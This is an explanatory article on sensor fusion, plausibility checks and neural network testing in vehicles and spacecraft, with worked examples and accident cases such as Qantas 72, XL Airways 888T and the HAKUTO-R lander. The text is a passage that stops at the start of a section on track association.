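# Sensor fusion failures and inadequate neural network training and testing in safety-critical systems

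## What sensor fusion is and how neural networks are trained and tested

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate of the state of a vehicle or its surroundings. A car may use a camera and a radar to estimate the distance to the next vehicle. An airliner compares readings from several airspeed sensors, and a lunar lander uses a laser range finder and inertial sensors to estimate its height. Software then acts on the combined estimate, often faster than a person could check it.

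Many of these vehicles now also carry neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numerical parameters to fit example data. The networks turn camera images, and increasingly radar and laser data, into lists of objects. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can injure people or do other serious damage, and in some fields the public has come to expect such failures to be very rare. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that a person who took one commercial jet flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Software can misjudge what is in front of a vehicle in several different ways, and these errors put safety records like that at risk.

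### What each sensor measures

A camera captures fine detail and colour, which help to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, and it gives an accurate direction to each object. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from cues such as apparent size, and the estimates are poor. Because a camera relies on available light, darkness can ruin the picture, as can rain on the lens.

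Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of the wave, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the sensor. Radar works in the dark and copes well with fog, rain and snow. Its weakness is resolution, because it measures an object's distance precisely but its side-to-side position only roughly, and it can miss small moving objects altogether (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*).

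Lidar does the same timing with laser light and builds a detailed three-dimensional shape from many points. The timing has to be very precise, since an error of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) shifts a point by 15 cm. Lidar works best at short to medium range, and bad weather degrades it sooner than it degrades radar.

An inertial measurement unit measures the vehicle's own motion, with gyroscopes for rotation and accelerometers for acceleration. Software adds up the rotation to get the vehicle's orientation and uses that orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. It then adds up the remaining acceleration to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position. Errors in each step carry over into the next, so the computed position drifts. If the orientation is off by a tenth of a degree, about 0.017 m/s² of gravity stays in the acceleration, and after one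 minute the computed position is off by about 30 m. Satellite positioning can correct the drift, except where tall buildings or trees block the signal.

Sensors are combined mainly because their weaknesses differ. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give camera and radar as the standard example. The radar supplies the distance and the camera supplies the direction, so the combined position is good in both.

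### From sensing to braking

An automated vehicle turns sensor data into driving commands in a series of steps. Detection finds the objects in one frame of data and gives each a position and a class, such as "cyclist". Tracking links detections over time into tracks. A track is the system's running record of one object's past positions, speed and class. To do this, the software must decide which new readings belong to which existing track, a step known as data association. Prediction forecasts where each tracked object will go. This is hard because, as the National Academies note, a good forecast of traffic has to capture social conventions as well as the laws of physics. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

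Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, stress that a fault at an early stage of this chain spreads to later stages. If the detector labels a cyclist as a parked motorcycle, for instance, the prediction step may forecast no movement, and the planner will leave too little room.

The steps also run at different speeds. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the detector handles about 30 images a second, the planner makes about 10 new plans a second, and the flight controller acts about 200 times a second. Readings from different sensors therefore rarely come from the same instant, and the software has to apply each reading at the time the sensor took it, which may be well before it arrived. During a delay of 30 milliseconds, a car closing on an obstacle at 30 m/s gets 0.9 m closer.

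### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Engineers can combine sensor data at different stages of processing. Early fusion combines the raw data. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods for road vehicles, describes a common form in which software projects radar points onto the camera image using a calibration matrix, a set of numbers that describes the position and orientation of one sensor relative to the other. A network then receives an image in which some pixels also carry a distance. Early fusion discards no data, but it needs accurate calibration. If a sensor has turned by one degree in its mounting, a point 100 m away appears 1.7 m to the side, roughly the width of a car.

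In intermediate fusion, each sensor's data first passes through its own neural network layers. These layers produce features, which are arrays of numbers that encode patterns such as edges and shapes. The system then combines the features, often on a grid that represents the scene from above, and further layers use the result to detect objects. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey covering camera and lidar methods, describes this approach as less dependent on exact calibration than early fusion.

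Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the resulting lists of objects. According to the same survey, it is modular and robust when one sensor partly fails. However, the merging step doesn't have access to the original pixels, so it can't recheck them if the camera's detector drops a faint pedestrian from its list. Zhong and colleagues found that open-source driving systems widely use late fusion because it is simple.

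Gammelli and colleagues recommend intermediate fusion inside a vehicle for most purposes. They would keep a separate path for raw data, such as an emergency brake that reads the radar directly, only where the safety case requires one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The choice of fusion method also affects how easily investigators can explain a crash. Late fusion leaves a log of what each sensor's detector reported, which investigators can compare with the merged list. Intermediate fusion weighs the sensors against one another inside the network, which makes it much harder to establish that a given sensor was correct.

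### How fusion weighs one reading against another

Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 42 m, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 2 m, and a radar puts it at 40 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. A plain average would give the worse sensor as much say as the better one. Inverse-variance weighting instead multiplies each reading by one over the square of its standard deviation:

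fused estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera gets a weight of 1/4 and the radar a weight of 1. The fused estimate is (10.5 + 40) / 1.25 = 40.4 m. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89 m, smaller than that of either sensor alone. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If they are correlated, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

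The formula also assumes that the stated standard deviations are correct. Suppose the camera's distance comes from a neural network with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 m, when its errors are really about 2 m. The camera's weight rises to 4, the fused estimate moves to 41.6 m, and the system reports a standard deviation of 0.45 m. The real figure is about 1.6 m, so the radar alone would have been more accurate. Neural networks often give inaccurate estimates of their own uncertainty, and Gammelli and colleagues advise correcting the stated values against real errors before fusion.

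The fused standard deviation also doesn't reflect how far apart the readings are. If the camera had put the object at 60 m, the fused estimate would have been 44 m, still with a standard deviation of 0.89 m, even though a 20 m gap almost certainly means that the readings come from different objects or that one of them is badly wrong. Many systems therefore add a plausibility check, a rule that discards a reading if it differs too much from the predicted value or from other sensors' readings.

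A Kalman filter extends the same weighting over time. In the predict step it moves the last estimate forward according to a model of motion and enlarges the uncertainty, because the model is imperfect. In the update step it corrects the prediction with the new reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = σ²(prediction) / (σ²(prediction) + σ²(reading))

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the sensor is precise and the prediction vague, and close to 0 in the opposite case. If the gap to the car ahead in the example is closing at 10 m/s, the filter predicts a gap of 39.4 m a tenth of a second later, and its variance has grown from 0.8 to, say, 1.0. The radar now reads 39.0 m, again with a variance of 1. K is therefore 0.5, the new estimate is 39.2 m, and the standard deviation falls to 0.71 m. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the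 prediction replacing the second sensor. The basic filter assumes that motion and measurement follow linear equations and that errors follow a bell curve. Neither assumption is quite true of a real vehicle, and engineers mostly use extended versions of the filter that approximate the nonlinear relationships.

### What counts as a fusion failure

A fusion failure is a wrong combined estimate caused by the way the software weighted, matched, rejected or timed the readings, even if a sensor had the right information. The overconfident camera above is an example of a weighting failure, while averaging a cyclist at 40 m with a van at 60 m is a matching failure.

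Zhong and colleagues use a narrower definition that a computer can check. A "fusion fault" occurs when the fused output is farther from the truth than the best single sensor's output by more than a set tolerance, and a "fusion error" occurs when the fusion method causes a crash. Without the tolerance, fusion that works as intended could count as a fault. If the car in the worked example really is 40 m away, the radar is exactly right and the fused 40.4 m is worse, though the weighting did what it should. Their experiments disregard errors of up to 4 m along the road, 1 m across it and 2.5 m/s in speed. The definition can miss fusion failures when the radar has only the distance right and the camera only the direction, because neither sensor is correct alone, even though good fusion would have found the object.

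In one simulated crash caused by a fusion failure, a bicyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead of a car running Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance product. The radar put the bicyclist at 3.9 m, while the camera put the nearest object at 11.8 m, with very low confidence. Openpilot used the radar on its own only when the car was moving slowly and close to something. Otherwise, it required a camera confidence above 50 percent before accepting that any vehicle was there. The fused output therefore showed nothing ahead, and the car accelerated into the bicyclist.

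To confirm that fusion caused a crash, the researchers reran the same drive, replacing only the fusion method with one that always picked the sensor whose reading was closest to the truth. If the crash no longer happened, they counted it as a fusion error. They found more than 150 such errors across two fusion methods. The test is strict and probably undercounts, because a better fusion method might also prevent some crashes that picking the best single sensor does not. It also requires the true positions and an exact replay, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

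After a real accident, investigators have to work out from logs and wreckage where in the chain the error occurred. The table shows five different errors in the same invented scene, in which a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead.

| Kind of error | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Mud covers the lens, and the camera delivers a brown blur. |
| Recognition error | The image is sharp, but the network labels the pedestrian as a signpost. |
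| Fusion failure | The radar places the pedestrian correctly, but the software discards the reading because the camera's confidence is low. |
| Prediction error | The system tracks the pedestrian correctly and forecasts that she will stop at the centre line; she walks on. |
| Planning error | The forecast is right, but the planner brakes too late. |

All five look alike from outside because the car fails to stop in each case, and they can be hard to tell apart even inside the software. Hu's *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), a General Motors study, gives a separate symptom for each of several faults that can all end in a missed object. Missing data produces a uniform image, a frozen feed produces identical consecutive frames, and a stalled program produces a long processing time. A recognition error has no such symptom, and Hu could detect it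 only by comparing the network's output with an independent reference. One accident can also involve several errors. For example, a sensor fault leads to a timing failure if a camera feed freezes and the fusion software accepts the old frame as new.

Whether a failure starts in a sensor or in how the system uses its readings determines what needs fixing. When the Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon too hard in June 2025, its laser range finder had given wrong altitudes over the last few kilometres, according to Han and colleagues. On that account, the trouble began with a sensor fault, and reweighting good readings would not have fixed it. A system can also fail when its sensors work. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car had detected the pedestrian seconds before it killed her.

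### How developers train and test a network

Developers train a perception network on labelled examples, typically images in which people have marked every car and pedestrian. The training program runs the network on some of these images and computes a loss, a number that grows with each missed object, wrong class or misplaced outline. It then changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

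Hu points out that this procedure minimises the average loss over the whole training set, so the network can still fail on particular images in that set. It may also fail on cases missing from the set, which is finite and cannot cover every situation on the road. According to the National Academies, even zero loss on the training images does not ensure that a network will perform well on new ones; the existing mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

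Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, and the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings, such as how confident a detection must be before it counts. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, some of that score is luck, so the team needs fresh data to measure the chosen version. A held-out test measures the trained network on data the team did not use to train it or, strictly, to choose it. The test set becomes a second validation set if the team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions. In driving footage recorded at 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random shuffle puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Developers can avoid this by assigning each whole drive to only one of the three parts.

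A network that finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its test set scores 99 percent. That score estimates the share it would find among new pedestrians from the same source, meaning the same cities, seasons and cameras in the same proportions. If the cases are independent, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The score does not show which 100 pedestrians the network missed, or whether they had something in common. It also does not apply to data from a different source. The National Academies cite a racing drone whose network, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human pilots won easily.

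For a vehicle, the relevant "source" is its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. This domain matters most for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits, because no driver is watching the road. Developers want to show that their test data cover the domain, but this means comparing a verbal description, such as "dry motorways in daylight", with a set of images. According to the National Academies, this is hard because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel, so "covered" has no obvious meaning, and because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose.

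According to the National Academies, deep neural networks cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, from 26 percent to under 3 percent. Safety standards for critical subsystems can require failure rates below one in a billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts mistakes per photograph and the second counts failures per hour of operation. A single missed frame rarely causes a crash when the next one arrives a thirtieth of a second later. A second sensor also helps. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in ten thousand. But separate tests of the two detectors cannot show whether the misses are independent, or what the fusion software does when only one sensor detects the pedestrian.

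## Redundant sensors that fail together and checks that reject correct readings

Engineers often install several sensors to measure the same quantity, so that the vehicle can survive the loss of one. This redundancy works if the sensors fail independently, so that two are rarely wrong at the same time, and if the system detects when their readings disagree and then uses the correct one.

Official inquiries have documented accidents in which each of these assumptions was false. The clearest cases come from aircraft and spacecraft, because most of the sensors involved deliver a single number, such as an angle or a height, and we can follow what the software did with it.

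### When sensors share an error

In the earlier worked example, the camera read 42 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the radar read 40 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The fused estimate had a standard deviation of 0.89 m, provided that the errors were independent. Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. A shared clock could cause this, because if it gives both readings a slightly wrong time, both distances are off in the same direction whenever the gap is changing.

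The fused estimate gives the camera a weight of 0.2 and the radar a weight of 0.8. The variance of a weighted sum is

variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2ρw₁w₂σ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation. The first two terms come to 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which is the variance that the filter reports. The last term adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 0.512. The true variance is therefore 1.312 and the true standard deviation is 1.15 m, worse than the radar alone, while the filter still reports 0.89 m. With these two sensors, fusion does harm once the correlation exceeds about 0.31.

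Engineers could correct the weights if they knew the correlation, but they seldom do, and it can change with the weather or the road. If the correlation could have any value, the safe choice for a single quantity like this one is to keep the radar's estimate of 40 m, with its 1 m uncertainty, and ignore the camera's estimate.

Correlated errors are also hard to detect, because sensors that err together still agree. The gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of 2.24 m when their errors are independent, but only 1.34 m when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlated readings therefore look more consistent, even though the fused estimate is worse.

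Errors can also be correlated over time. Suppose a radar reads 1 m too far on every measurement of a parked car. If a Kalman filter treats the errors as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, it will report a standard deviation of 0.1 m after a hundred readings, even though its estimate is still 1 m too far.

Car sensors are exposed to shared faults too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for faults that combine several causes. A deliberate attack can also mislead two types of sensor at once. Their errors are then not independent at all, because the attacker chooses when and how both go wrong.

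### The beta factor

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event or flaw that disables or misleads several redundant parts at once. A simple way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which nuclear safety analysts introduced in the 1970s. It divides each channel's failures into those that affect only that channel and a fraction, β, that affect all channels together. If each channel has a probability p of failing in a given hour, then for two channels

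chance that both fail in the same hour ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

If two channels each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail together at a rate of 0.00000001 per hour, or once in 100 million hours. If 5 percent of the failures are shared (β = 0.05), the rate rises to about 0.000005 per hour, or once in 200,000 hours. That is 500 times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures come from shared causes.

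Shared failures make better components less useful than one might expect. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable, independent double failures become a hundred times rarer, but shared failures become only ten times rarer. A third channel of the same design hardly helps, because in this model a shared failure disables all three.

The model's weak point is β. For most equipment, shared failures are too rare to measure β directly, so engineers estimate it from features such as physical separation and differences in design, and any error in the estimate changes the result almost in proportion. The model also treats all failures alike, although two dead sensors are much easier to notice than two sensors that give the same plausible, wrong value.

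### Two frozen sensors against a working one

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets it. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. On an Airbus, the flight control computers use the measurement to push the nose down before the aircraft stalls, a function called angle-of-attack protection.

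On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 flying as XL Airways Germany 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people aboard. It was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. David and Sartorius, who investigated the crash with colleagues at the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describe the inquiry in *Hands across the sea* (2011). Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required them to. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude.

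The two sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report, which put the frozen readings at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were normal for cruise. The monitoring system did not warn the crew because it checked for disagreement between the sensors, and the two agreed.

The crew then tried to demonstrate the protections by slowing down until they activated. Airbus's manual for such checks specifies an altitude of 14,000 ft, but the crew improvised the check at about 4,000 ft, on the approach to the airport. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose while the two frozen sensors stayed at about 4 degrees. The protections never activated, and the minimum speeds on the cockpit display were too low. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle of attack,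 so investigators concluded that the third sensor was working. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the warning.

David and Sartorius report that the protections were inhibited because the two sensors were blocked at identical values. This happened because of how the computers vote. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011), on another Airbus accident, explains the voting logic for the A330 and A340. The software compares each of the three readings with the median, or middle value, and rejects one that stays too far from it. If two sensors are wrong by similar amounts, the median is wrong too, so the software rejects the correct sensor and averages the two incorrect ones. Airbus had already identified this scenario for the A320's algorithm.

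One other comparison on board did reveal the error. The aircraft calculated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The results differed, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison worked because water in a vane could not affect the calculation based on fuel burned.

The vote was only one cause of the crash. The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, and listed the blocked sensors as a contributing condition. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA's report also cited the crew's lack of training and experience in such flights. During the deceleration, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the crew applied full thrust, the nose rose too far, and they did not use the manual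 trim wheel to correct it.

The sensors had passed waterproofing tests, but David and Sartorius found that the sensors could be mounted differently in those tests than on the aircraft. They called this a safety loophole but did not consider it a cause of the accident. Investigators tested a sensor and confirmed that a small amount of water was enough to block it once frozen.

A single cleaning can therefore cause simultaneous failures that were calculated to be rare. For the A330 and A340, Airbus used the equipment makers' failure analyses to estimate that the chance of two air data units delivering wrong angles at the same time was less than one in a billion per flight hour. This estimate depends heavily on the units failing independently. For example, two units with independent failure rates of about 0.00003 per hour would reach that figure, but if 5 percent of their failures had a shared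 cause, the rate of simultaneous failures would be more than a thousand times higher.

A similar failure happened in November 2014. AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015) reports that ice blocked two of the three angle-of-attack probes on an Airbus A321 climbing towards 31,000 ft. This time the protection activated when it should not have, and the aircraft pitched down into a descent of up to 4,000 ft per minute. The crew levelled off at 27,000 ft, and none of the 109 people aboard was hurt. *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue*, an analysis by the security firm Pen Test Partners, states that the vote discarded the only valid reading.

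The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *AD 2015-0135R3*, a directive that requires airlines to replace certain sensors. It also removes a special emergency procedure from the flight manual for aircraft with specified combinations of sensors and flight control computers.

### Noticing that sensors disagree

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler problem in its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. Because MCAS did not combine their readings, the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, were not fusion failures in the sense used here.

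Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated the first of them, Lion Air flight 610. It found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. The right sensor was correct, but MCAS did not compare the two and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The committee also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and counter the problem. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software enabled it only for airlines that had bought an optional display. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots did not get the alert.

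Duplicated electronics do not necessarily provide a second measurement. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes the angle-of-attack sensors on an older 737, in which each vane turns two electrical resolvers, one connected to the stall management computer and the other to the air data unit. A bent vane would corrupt both signals, so comparing them could reveal a broken resolver or wire but would miss a fault in the vane.

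Boeing's revised software compares the left and right sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than a set amount. The software can tell that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. This is enough when the aircraft can fly safely without the function. Some carmakers have removed radar altogether, so it can no longer disagree with the other sensors.

In other cases the system detects the fault but cannot handle it alone. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. As the Flight Safety Foundation recounts from the BEA's final report, the flight control system worked as designed. It rejected the unreliable air data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverted to a mode with fewer protections. The software correctly recognised this common-cause failure, but without airspeed data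 it could only hand over to the pilots. They lost control, and all 228 people aboard died.

### How a plausibility check works

Voting needs at least three readings. A plausibility check can judge a single reading by comparing it with what the system expected. The difference between them is often called the surprise, or innovation:

surprise = reading − expected value

The expected value has an error of its own, and so does the reading. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the surprise should have a typical size of

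expected spread = √(σ²(expected value) + σ²(reading))

The software divides the surprise by this spread and discards the reading if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, often 3 or more. The same test can compare two sensors. In the example where the camera measured 60 m and the radar measured 40 m, the gap is 20 m and the expected spread is 2.24 m, which gives a ratio of 8.9, so the readings should not be averaged. The original readings of 42 m and 40 m give a ratio of 0.9 and pass.

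Suppose a spacecraft is descending towards the Moon. Its navigation software estimates the altitude at 2,000 m, with a standard deviation of 50 m, but its altimeter reads 5,000 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m. The difference is 3,000 m, and its expected standard deviation is √(50² + 10²) ≈ 51 m. The difference is about 59 times that standard deviation, so the software rejects the reading at any normal threshold.

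This is the right result if the altimeter has broken. But if the spacecraft has just flown over the edge of a cliff 3,000 m high, the altimeter is correct and the stated 50 m is too small, because it covered the uncertainty in the spacecraft's motion but not the shape of the ground. If the engineers had allowed for the cliff with a standard deviation of 1,500 m, the ratio would have been 2. The filter would have accepted the reading and moved its estimate almost all the way to 5,000 m, because the altimeter was by far the more precise source.

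One rejection also makes the next more likely. Without the altimeter, the filter continues from its own prediction, so the next reading of about 5,000 m again differs too much from it. The prediction's standard deviation grows during this time, but with a threshold of 3 it would have to reach about 1,000 m before the software accepted the altimeter again.

### A correct altimeter rejected over the Moon

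Something very similar happened to HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, in April 2023. According to the company's analysis, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on.

The lander continued its descent using its own altitude estimate. When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It descended slowly until it ran out of fuel and then fell. This was a fusion failure because the software discarded a correct altitude reading from a working sensor.

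ispace had included the check to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter, and it had run many landing simulations. However, it changed the landing site after the critical design review in 2021. The simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route, so they did not show what the check would do at the crater rim. The check also depended on an assumption about the ground that the change of site had made false.

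### A saturated sensor trusted over Mars

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its software made the opposite mistake. The agency's inquiry found that the problem began when the parachute opened. The lander swung faster than predicted, and its inertial measurement unit saturated, meaning it reached the highest rotation rate it could report. The unit's saturation flag stayed on for about a second, much longer than the designers expected.

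During that second, the guidance software added up the rotation as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The computed orientation was off by about 165 degrees and showed the lander as nearly upside down.

The radar altimeter then began to measure the distance to the ground. The software converted distance along the radar beam into height by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a beam distance of 4 km becomes a height of about −3.9 km, below the surface of Mars. The software released the parachute, fired the braking engines for only a few seconds and switched to its landed mode while the lander was still about 3.7 km up.

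The radar measured the distance correctly, but the software combined it with an orientation that was no longer reliable. A check comparing the radar and inertial data detected an inconsistency. However, the software was designed to use the radar after a short time regardless, since the lander could not land without it. The software did not check whether the orientation was wrong, nor did it rule out a negative altitude.

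The inquiry found that engineers had underestimated the uncertainty in their model of the parachute's motion. They had also assumed that the saturation flag would last only about 15 milliseconds, and nobody had recorded the actual duration when accepting the hardware. The simulations therefore did not combine a violent swing with a long saturation, as happened in flight. Feeding the guidance software a saturated signal for a full second would have exposed the error, even without an accurate model of the parachute.

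### Bad readings accepted on Qantas 72

Qantas flight 72 is the best documented of these cases, because the ATSB traced the fault forward from the sensor data to the movement of the tail, and back to a design change made in 1991. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched down. It did so again less than three minutes later. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

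The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, each supplying an angle of attack. The first began sending brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid. Its processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The other two units worked normally, so a correct angle was always available.

The flight control computers used the median of the three values for most measurements, but for the angle of attack they used the average of sensors 1 and 2. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could shift in the same way, and the median would match one of them even if the left sensor was more accurate.

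The computers protected this average from false readings in two ways. If one sensor differed too much from the median for more than a second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. In the meantime, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value. They then had to take a fresh reading, and they accepted the first sample without comparing it with the other sensors or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change. The table shows the first pitch-down as Airbus later reconstructed it in simulation.

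| Time from first spike | Sensor 1 | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Correct, about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike begins | 2.3°, held in memory |
| Before 1.0 s | First spike ends, too soon for the unit to be rejected | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 s | A second spike reads 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

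At 26 degrees, the computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall. One protective function moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and another added 6 degrees. The captain's control inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. If the computers had used the median of the three sensors, about 2.3 degrees, neither function would have activated.

The check usually worked. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Even on Qantas 72, the computers filtered out almost all of the spikes. Only spikes 1.2 seconds apart got through. By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only known case. The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 0.000000036 per flight hour, which met the certification guidance for an event of this severity.

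Airbus had tested the flight control system extensively, using simulators that could inject hundreds of different inputs, a ground rig with the real hardware, and instrumented test aircraft. A flight test led to the flaw. The original algorithm, taken from the A320, had no 1.2-second memory. In December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 on a test A340 were temporarily wrong, and the algorithm rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this and added the memory period. The new version passed further simulations, tests and a safety assessment.

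The safety assessment had described the outcome, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it listed was two units delivering wrong data at the same time. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not include repeated, unmarked spikes either.

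In hindsight, sending a second spike at the end of the memory period would have found the problem. The ATSB advises designers to try different inputs in each mode of operation, particularly at the transitions between modes. The end of the memory period was worth testing separately because it was one of the few points at which the rules for accepting data changed, even though, as Airbus pointed out, nobody can test every combination of inputs to such a complex system.

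Airbus first issued a procedure for pilots to switch off a faulty unit. When a different Qantas A330 developed the same fault in December 2008, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB also lists simpler safeguards that would have prevented the accident or reduced its effects, such as a limit on how quickly each sensor's reading could change, a check for impossible values, and a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. Each safeguard could also have rejected correct readings.

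### Accepting bad data or rejecting good data

Any plausibility check can reject a correct reading or accept a wrong one, and changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The next table shows this for the invented lunar spacecraft, whose expected spread was 51 m. It assumes that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the software checks 25 readings a second, the rate at which the A330 compared its angle-of-attack sensors.

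| Threshold | How often a good reading is rejected | Largest surprise accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About every 15 seconds | 153 m |
| 4 | About every 10 minutes | 204 m |
| 5 | About every 19 hours | 255 m |

Losing one good reading every 15 seconds does little harm if the next one arrives 0.04 seconds later. The software can do more harm by permanently ignoring the sensor, as HAKUTO-R's did with its altimeter after one change in the terrain. A higher threshold would not have helped the invented spacecraft at the cliff, since no sensible threshold would accept a reading that differed from the prediction by 59 times the expected spread. The expected spread was too small because its calculation did not account for the cliff.

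Software can tell a brief spike from a real change in the ground by waiting to see whether the reading persists. It can therefore keep monitoring a rejected sensor and restore it if its readings remain consistent. But the frozen vanes on 888T were also consistent for the rest of the flight. Software can check for unusually steady values, although a working vane may also barely move for a while in smooth cruise.

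Comparing a reading with a different physical quantity is more promising, because one fault is less likely to corrupt both. A comparison with the aircraft's weight exposed the frozen vanes near Perpignan, and a rule against negative altitudes would have exposed Schiaparelli's wrong orientation estimate. Such a rule can detect an error, but it may not identify which input to discard.

The right balance also depends on what the vehicle can do without the reading. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, so its software can switch the function off over a modest disagreement between sensors. Air France 447 still had pilots to take over, though they were unable to recover the aircraft. A lander has no crew and cannot stop halfway down, so permanently rejecting its only direct measurement of height is almost certain to end the mission. Its designers therefore need a second way to measure height, or a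 rule for when to accept the altimeter again.

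## Detected objects that the system fails to track correctly

A car's lidar produces a cloud of points from a street full of people, vehicles and poles, but the points aren't labeled by object. Before the software can combine readings of an object, it has to work out which readings belong to that object. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because every object may still appear in the right place on an engineer's screen. The errors show up in the software's predictions of where the objects will go next.

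### Matching new readings to existing tracks

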